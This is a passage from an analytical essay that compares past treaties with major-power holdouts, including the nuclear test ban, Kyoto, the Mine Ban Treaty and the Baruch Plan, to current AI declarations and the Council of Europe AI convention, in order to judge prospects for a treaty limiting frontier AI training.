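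The weakest-link model is the better guide to limits on frontier training, if it is applied only to states that can train frontier models. Most countries could stay out without doing much harm, as long as nobody built large data centres there to escape the treaty. If the United States or China stayed out, the other members could not make up for it.

### The test ban and its 44 states

A minimum participation clause can help with both free-rider and weakest-link problems. If the ten states in the free-rider example agreed that the treaty would take effect only once all of them had joined, each would have to choose between 6.5 and nothing. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice use a similar argument in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* to explain why countries tempted to free-ride accept such clauses. In their model, though, only some of the countries join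 the treaty. In a weakest-link problem, the clause protects each state from restraining itself while another holds out.

A clause that requires every listed state to ratify a treaty works only if they all want the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) must be ratified by 44 states before it can take effect. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China wanted India, Pakistan and Israel to be bound first. India saw the clause as an attempt to force it to join.

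On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Approval needed 67 votes, but only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its weapons reliable without testing them. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

By September 2026, the treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Each holdout can cite another as a reason to wait, as China can with the United States, India with China and Pakistan with India.

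Elsewhere the treaty is close to universal. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. Governments had by then held fourteen conferences to bring it into force.

Even so, nuclear tests have become rare. Countries carried out more than two thousand between 1945 and 1996, but since then only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017, have openly tested. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) says that every signatory complies with the treaty. American governments dispute that and have accused Russia of very small secret tests.

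The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably part of the reason nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, and any government considering a test knows it would be ending a long pause in testing. However, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States held their last tests between 1990 and 1992, before the treaty existed. They had carried out so many that they could maintain their weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, though neither has signed the treaty.

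The restraint is also weaker than under a treaty in force, because members cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries, and in 2026 Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any new test could set off others, The Korea Times reports. A compute treaty that never entered into force might restrain its members even less. Seismographs on other continents can detect a nuclear explosion but not a training run, and AI developers, unlike the nuclear powers of 1996, have not finished the experiments they most want to do.

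### The Senate, the League and Kyoto

The Senate had already kept the United States out of a much larger agreement, the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson had helped to design the League, and its covenant formed part of the Treaty of Versailles. Republican senators, led by Henry Cabot Lodge, wanted reservations, above all to protect Congress's power over going to war. Wilson told his supporters to reject them. In the final vote on 19 March 1920, the treaty with reservations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of two thirds.

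The Treaty of Versailles failed in the United States at the second level of Putnam's two-level game, approval at home. The Senate would have approved the treaty if seven of the Democrats who followed Wilson had changed their votes, although Wilson might then have refused to ratify it.

The League of Nations began work without the United States, and this made economic sanctions, the League's main weapon, less credible. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade but did not cut off oil, partly because American companies could have supplied it. The American absence was a real obstacle, but it was also a convenient excuse for Britain and France, which feared a war with Italy and still hoped for Mussolini's help against Germany.

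The United States Senate stated its objections to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change before negotiators had finished it. In July 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. But governments had agreed in Berlin two years earlier that the talks would produce no new commitments for developing countries, so no text could satisfy both the Berlin mandate and the resolution. American negotiators still accepted the protocol in December 1997. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

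Kyoto's participation clause was more flexible than the test ban's. It required ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich and former communist countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent, so the others could bring the protocol into force without it, but only if Russia, with 17 per cent, ratified. Russia used this position to win European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

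Barrett says Kyoto failed mainly because it lacked a way to enforce its limits. That problem is connected to American absence. Canada, unlike the United States, ratified the treaty, but it missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2012 before anyone could penalise it. Stronger penalties for members might have made Canada leave sooner, unless the treaty also penalised leaving.

### Germany leaves Geneva, 1933

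About sixty states met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. The Treaty of Versailles had already limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, and Germany demanded equality, meaning that the others should either disarm to its level or let it rearm. France wanted guarantees of its security first. The German government walked out in September as a bargaining tactic and came back after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the principle of equality in December.

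Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. That October, Britain, with French and American support, proposed that other countries start disarming to Germany's level only after a trial period of about four years. On 14 October, Germany left both the World Disarmament Conference and the League of Nations. The terms gave Hitler a good pretext, but he had already decided to rearm, and a better offer probably would not have kept Germany in the talks for long.

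After Germany walked out of the World Disarmament Conference in October 1933, the conference met occasionally until 1934 and produced no treaty. France would not cut its army while Germany was free to expand its own, so Germany's departure ended the prospect of general disarmament. But its absence does not fully explain the failure, because France and Germany had already failed to agree during the previous twenty months, when both were mostly present.

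### Banning mines without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, is the best case for going ahead without major powers. After parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed only to restrict the mines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside that convention. The United States joined the talks late and left when the others refused to exempt its mines in Korea. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026) counts 122 signatories in 1997 and notes that the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

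Much of the harm from a landmine falls on people who live where it is laid. A country that clears its own fields benefits whether or not Russia does the same, so the Mine Ban Treaty was worth joining even without the great powers. A limit on AI training is very different, because a country that stops its own developers is still exposed to the risks from developers everywhere else.

Supporters also hoped that the treaty would shame outsiders into changing their conduct, and the American record gives that hope some support. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines for more than two decades and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It exported none until it sent some to Ukraine under President Biden, and it paid for more mine clearance than any other country. But Congress had stopped American exports in 1992,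 five years before the treaty, so some of this restraint came from the public campaign behind it and might have happened without a treaty. The restraint was also easy to reverse. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy allowing American forces to use mines anywhere in the world.

Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. The treaty seems to have influenced another country outside it that had little need of mines, but failed to restrain Russia, which wanted them for a war.

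Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty did not stop its neighbours from joining. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, and Finland in 2012, according to ICDS. Giving up mines carried little risk while an invasion seemed unlikely, but it looked much more dangerous after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave the withdrawal dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

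After these departures, 161 of the treaty's 166 parties remain. Most are far from Russia, and the reasons the five gave for leaving don't apply to them. But the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, cited by the United Nations, warns that the treaty faces its most serious challenge in decades. Civilians made up 90 per cent of recorded casualties in 2024.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The treaty requires six months' notice and does not let a withdrawal take effect while the country is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. At a meeting in December, which Abramson notes Ukraine did not attend, the other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Drafters of a compute treaty could copy the rule against leaving in wartime, when governments would most want to leave. But the rule might deter some governments from joining,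 and the Ukrainian case suggests that a country fighting for its survival would ignore it.

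## The Baruch Plan of 1946

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international agency. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on it in 1946, and the plan failed. People who discuss a treaty on AI probably cite this failure more than any other, because the circumstances seem familiar. The technology was new and frightening, one country was ahead, and its government proposed international control before its rivals had caught up.

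Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, and others as evidence that governments will consider radical ideas after a shock. The campaigner Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants a US-China treaty inspired by the plan. The coalition is trying to convince a dozen people who might persuade President Trump, and it points out that Truman's government presented the plan on the day Trump was born. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are less hopeful, concluding that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail.

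### The American plan and the Soviet reply

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the members of the Security Council and Canada. The American government had no detailed position to present to it. In January Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, which was ready in March.

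The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would not work, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single country would have them all. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment.

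Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position. Baruch opened on 14 June by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had kept the idea of an international authority but wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own plan.

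| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | Governments keep them |
| Early steps | States share information in stages | A survey of uranium and other raw materials | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
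| Violations | No set punishment | Punishment without a veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The order of the steps was the hardest problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal where its uranium was while the United States still had its bombs. If the United States then abandoned the plan, it would have learned what to attack and lost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

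Gromyko's plan instead put the risk on the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building some. Trading small concessions in turn would also have been awkward, because the United States had only about seven bombs in January 1946 and did not want Moscow to know how few it had.

The talks went on for six months. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs while everyone else submitted to controls. On 30 December ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposal then went to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there but hardly needed to use it, because the United States would not give up its bombs under a treaty that left the Soviet Union free to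 build them.

The negotiation stalled after that. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post comparing the plan with proposals to pause AI, says the haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Commission was dissolved in 1952.

### Baruch's authority and his terms

Baruch had far more authority than most negotiators. He largely wrote his own instructions, whereas Arthur Dean had no authority to propose a specific number of inspections in 1962. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and chose friends with little knowledge of atomic matters as his advisers. Truman gave him this freedom mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch, but soon regretted it. Stalin decided Soviet policy himself and left his diplomats little room, but six months was plenty of time for him to send new instructions to New York if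 he had wanted a deal.

Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made the talks harder. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it achieved nothing, because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war or the threat of it, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop the other powers from fighting. Baruch could hardly give up the point, because he had told the American public so often that it was essential. In early December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto need not apply to the daily work of a control commission. This was a real concession, though it left punishment subject to the veto.

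A different envoy would still have faced most of the same difficulties. Like Baruch's plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report left the American bombs until last and gave no date for ending their production. It would have put Soviet mines under an agency that a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, expected to be American in practice. Truman shared Baruch's caution, writing to him in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The Senate would also have had to approve any treaty, and senators were unlikely to be more generous than Baruch. His terms probably affected the bitterness of the argument more than its outcome.

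### What Washington had already decided

The American government thought it could do without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret programme to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed controlled 97 per cent of output. He could dismiss critics because they did not know about the programme. Truman believed Groves, although two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote in the Commission.

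This mistake gave the Americans less reason to compromise. A government that expects its monopoly to last twenty years loses little if talks fail, so it can hold out for terms that carry almost no risk, while one that expects four years has reason to trade the monopoly while it is still worth something. Secrecy kept the Americans from correcting the error and confused them about their own strength. One military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 bombs. An American government that overestimated how far its AI companies were ahead of China's would have a similar reason to offer too little.

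But better estimates might not have rescued the plan. Many officials wanted the bomb because the United States was demobilising and had too few troops to defend western Europe against a Soviet invasion. That reason would have remained even if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviets would get the blame.

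### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

The strongest evidence that Stalin would have refused comes from his bomb project, which he accelerated after Hiroshima. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, with some reason, since their reports could have guided an attack. Some Americans were openly calling for one. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

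Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." People often quote the first remark as proof that no plan could have worked. But if the second gives Stalin's reason, his refusal depended partly on what he expected from the Americans, and a credible offer to disarm early, which nobody made, might have tested it. Gromyko was also recalling another man's thinking long after the event, and his account conveniently places some of the blame on the Americans.

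Historians disagree about how to divide the blame for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe's survey of the literature cites Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. The order of the steps and Baruch's refusal to compromise support this view, although the months that Oppenheimer and the others spent on the original report suggest that some Americans were sincere. David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give more weight to Stalin's commitment to the bomb, and Craig and Radchenko think Gromyko's plan was itself propaganda. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other required. His view fits the evidence best, because each side had sensible reasons, given its position, to reject the other's order of steps.

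On this reading, both governments had fixed their positions before Baruch spoke, and no terms would have satisfied both. Soviet abstention does not explain the failure well on its own, since the Soviet Union attended throughout and would have joined a treaty on Gromyko's terms, though Stalin might have cheated on it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as rough equality in weapons or much less conflict over Europe. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's suggestion that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

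### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1968 the same two powers did agree on a nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the talks as a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow, which both expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons.

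Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compared the two cases in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025). According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from preventing others from acquiring nuclear weapons. They infer that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

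The comparison is useful, but by 1968 the balance of power had changed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan had. They kept their arsenals and promised only to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty could enter into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it, and France and China stayed out until 1992. An equivalent for AI would let the United States and China go on building frontier models while they kept other countries from doing so. That might reduce the number of places where something could go wrong, but it would not slow the two leaders.

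The superpowers' 1972 agreements are better evidence that equality can make rivals limit themselves. The two sides froze their numbers of missile launchers and restricted missile defences, and each could check the other largely by satellite. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of why the 1946 attempt failed, appeared as American officials prepared for the next round of arms talks. A ceiling on training compute would resemble the 1972 limits more than the Baruch Plan, because both countries would keep their companies and their existing models.

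Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that verified limits would be enough. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1972 limits on missile defences are only a partial exception, since both sides kept enough missiles to destroy each other and doubted that the defences would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore return to the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an international monopoly on the dangerous technology. But the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is the main evidence of how governments respond to that idea.

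### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from how far the proposal got. Within a year of Hiroshima, putting dangerous atomic plants under an international authority had gone from a scientists' idea to official American policy. Some officials who cared mainly about national power helped get it adopted but abandoned it as soon as it required compromise. A sudden AI disaster might produce similar support, which might disappear as quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into one case, because a single large shock could have changed its outcome.

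The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could run power stations with less supervision. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and it has never worked well enough to rely on. A treaty that let developers publish powerful AI models because their safeguards supposedly couldn't be removed would take a similar risk.

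The analogy is weaker in other respects. Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI and already earn a great deal from it. A government that agreed to a ceiling would have to impose it on those companies, which could lobby against it before and after ratification. Baruch faced a small version of this problem and dealt with it by proposing to leave mining and refining in private hands.

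In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In AI, several American companies have similar capabilities, and Chinese developers are much closer to them than Soviet scientists were to the American ones. This ought to make a fair bargain easier to reach, because neither country would have to disarm while the other only promised not to arm. But it could make restraint harder to maintain, since a small secret advance might be enough to take the lead. Nuclear rivals could stop worrying about small differences once each could retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

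Unlike a bomb, software can be copied. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow information from the American project, but Soviet engineers still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. Someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style institutions may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that others can monitor. Training a frontier model fits that description fairly well, but running a copied one often does not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from sector-specific rules.

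The delegates of 1946 had all seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No use of AI in war has given governments a similar shared picture of the danger, and they still disagree about how serious it is. This makes any government less likely to adopt a proposal as radical as Baruch's as official policy. The lack of a shared picture might not make agreement much less likely, though, because the bombings that persuaded Oppenheimer's group to propose international control also persuaded Stalin to speed up work on his own bomb.

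## AI declarations and conventions that major powers declined

Governments have not proposed anything for AI as ambitious as the Baruch Plan. Since 2023 they have mostly negotiated non-binding declarations, along with one treaty on AI and human rights. The United States and China have each declined some of these texts, although a government gives up very little by endorsing a declaration.

### Who endorsed what

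The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. In 2024, Seoul hosted the general AI summit in May and the REAIM summit in September.

Governments can often endorse a declaration after the meeting ends, so the counts below depend on when they were taken. The totals for military AI come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by the Singaporean research institute RSIS. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives the figure for the last day of the meeting in A Coruña, Spain.

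| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states (as of February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 states (as of February 2026) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 states on 5 February, 40 by 26 February | No | No | Yes |
| General, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU at the summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
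| General, Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 states and the EU at the summit | Yes | No | Yes |
| General, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations on 11 February | No | Yes | No |
| General, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 states and organisations by 21 February | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The totals for the general summits are a poor measure of whether support is growing or shrinking, because Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, where every government endorsed the declaration, whereas India invited most of the world. The military figures are easier to interpret. Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 signed on the day, and only five more had joined three weeks later. The United States and China were just two of the 45 that had not signed by then.

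### Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley summit dealt with the dangers of the most advanced models. When France hosted the Paris summit, it broadened the subject and put investment first. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, complains that the organisers had almost entirely removed those dangers from the programme. Companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city instead.

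The British government said the Paris statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. A firmer passage on governance might have satisfied Britain, but it would have given Vance more to object to.

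The Times reported during the summit that the Americans had also told the French the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text called for "sustainable" AI and referred to the UN's work, so if the report was right, France ignored at least two of the three conditions. Many observers also suspected that the language on diversity and inclusion put off the new administration. Britain may have wanted to avoid siding against Washington. Chatham House notes that the British government had promised to regulate AI but concentrated on attracting American investment and aligning more closely with the United States.

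A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration that set out voluntary initiatives and contained no firm commitments. The United States could therefore endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### A Coruña

The A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action*, listed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". RSIS finds that the document adopted only two of the five main recommendations made in September 2025 by an independent commission set up through the summits. It left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue, and a network of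 experts. Leaving out the nuclear agreement was probably necessary to get British and French signatures, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons in 2025.

China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", according to a Chinese foreign ministry account translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also wanted the UN to play a role. The account gives no reason for China declining a document that took the same position on human control.

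Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered several reasons for China's refusal. He thought "responsible use" was too vague, the text did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that had started early, and China needed room to catch up. He said the United States refused because it wanted to keep its technological lead and write rules with allies instead of with China. These are a journalist's interpretations, and his account of American motives is hostile, but his explanation of China's refusal fits what Chinese officials say elsewhere about Western dominance of technology.

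Delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts. RSIS mentions that in the preceding weeks the United States had threatened to annex Greenland. These tensions may explain why other governments held back, but they are a less convincing explanation for Washington, which had refused the Paris statement a year earlier. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Her explanation contradicts Jin's only if both apply to the same governments.

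The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear ending up more restricted than their adversaries. His explanation applies only to governments that expected the 20 principles to influence their own armed forces or lead to stricter rules later, because a government that meant to ignore the principles could have signed them without restricting itself.

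The Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, to reach more countries. RSIS therefore considers it misleading to say, as some observers have, that states lost interest in the summits because the General Assembly had taken up the issue. But a government could still prefer the UN to the summits, as China says it does. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the summit that the series had reached "an inflection point", according to UNIDIR (2026). RSIS notes that the summit ended without any sign of another meeting.

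### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people whose rights an AI system has significantly affected must be able to obtain information about the system and challenge its decisions.

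Article 3 of the convention, published by the Council of Europe (2024), narrows these duties considerably:

- Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.
- For all other private activity, a party must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice at any time.
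- Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though other international law still covers these.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty requires governments to address the risks that private companies create, but lets each government decide how. Critics often say that it exempts companies, which is slightly too strong. The treaty would not limit how large a model a company could train.

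*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with people involved. The United States took part as an observer without a vote but had great influence because many European governments cared more about wide participation than about a strict text. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. In Putnam's terms, the small American win-set strengthened the country's bargaining position. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

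The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the Council of Europe's AI convention to cover private companies unless a state opted out. It did not get this, but it secured a requirement that every party declare how it will deal with private companies. The concession had little effect within the EU, where the AI Act already regulates companies.

The Europeans wanted to exempt national security from the treaty. American officials wanted it to cover security agencies, arguing that this would keep out governments such as China's, which would not accept such limits. EU member states insisted that security was a national responsibility, and the Commission had no mandate to include it. The Americans eventually gave way. Both exemptions were therefore granted to secure participation, but the United States demanded only the first.

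The Commission's lack of a mandate also delayed the talks, because its officials deliberately slowed them until the member states gave it negotiating authority in November 2022. The delay ended once the Commission had that authority, because the EU wanted a treaty. Serious negotiations began the following spring and finished in March 2024.

### A treaty with one ratification

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. By 15 June 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*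 listed no other ratification.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to LexBlog. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. The EU represents 27 countries but counts as one ratification, and it is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the 27 has signed separately, so the three members would probably have to come from the fifteen others that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

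One reason for the slow progress is ordinary domestic procedure. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests another, which is that entry into force would create a conference of the parties to interpret the treaty and monitor how governments carry it out. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments show their support for human rights. That description seems fair for now, but two years is not long for such a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force. It later became influential well beyond Europe, and the United States joined it.

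Hoxtell considers American ratification of the AI convention highly unlikely under President Trump. The register still lists the United States as a signatory, so the country should not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the text is flexible enough that few actions would clearly do so. The Europeans had accepted a weaker treaty to get an American signature, and the next American government did not want to ratify it. The concession also helped to bring in Britain, Canada and Japan, though none of them had ratified by October.

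The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* infers from the treaty's exemptions that talks at the UN may not produce a binding treaty. The inference is reasonable for a treaty with the same scope. If a group made up mostly of democracies could not agree to cover their security agencies, adding Russia and China would hardly make agreement easier. A treaty limited to frontier training would raise different objections, since it would not restrict most government uses of AI.

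### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly approved the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The United States did not demand a vote, which would have gained it little because the Assembly decides by majority.

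A month later, on the day before the UN launched the dialogue, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that no other country opposed the project in the debate. The United States then missed the launch, though Microsoft and Meta attended. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

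In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had objected that international bodies tended to promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence in them was growing. It preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", so he saw little danger that would justify international rules.

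Declining to join such agreements was a change in American policy. During Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

China has consistently supported UN work on AI and says that rules should not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS thinks China also hopes to weaken American leadership, and Chinese speeches at the UN criticised American export controls. China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the number later reached 38. The organisation is meant to help members share technology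 and coordinate national strategies, which constrains China much less than a limit on its own developers would.

The dialogue's annual meetings were to begin in Geneva in 2026, alongside a UN technology summit. CSIS expected the American rejection to make them much less relevant in the short term. But the dialogue had no mandate to negotiate limits, so American support would have brought it more attention and no power over frontier developers.

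### Whether refusing a non-binding text matters

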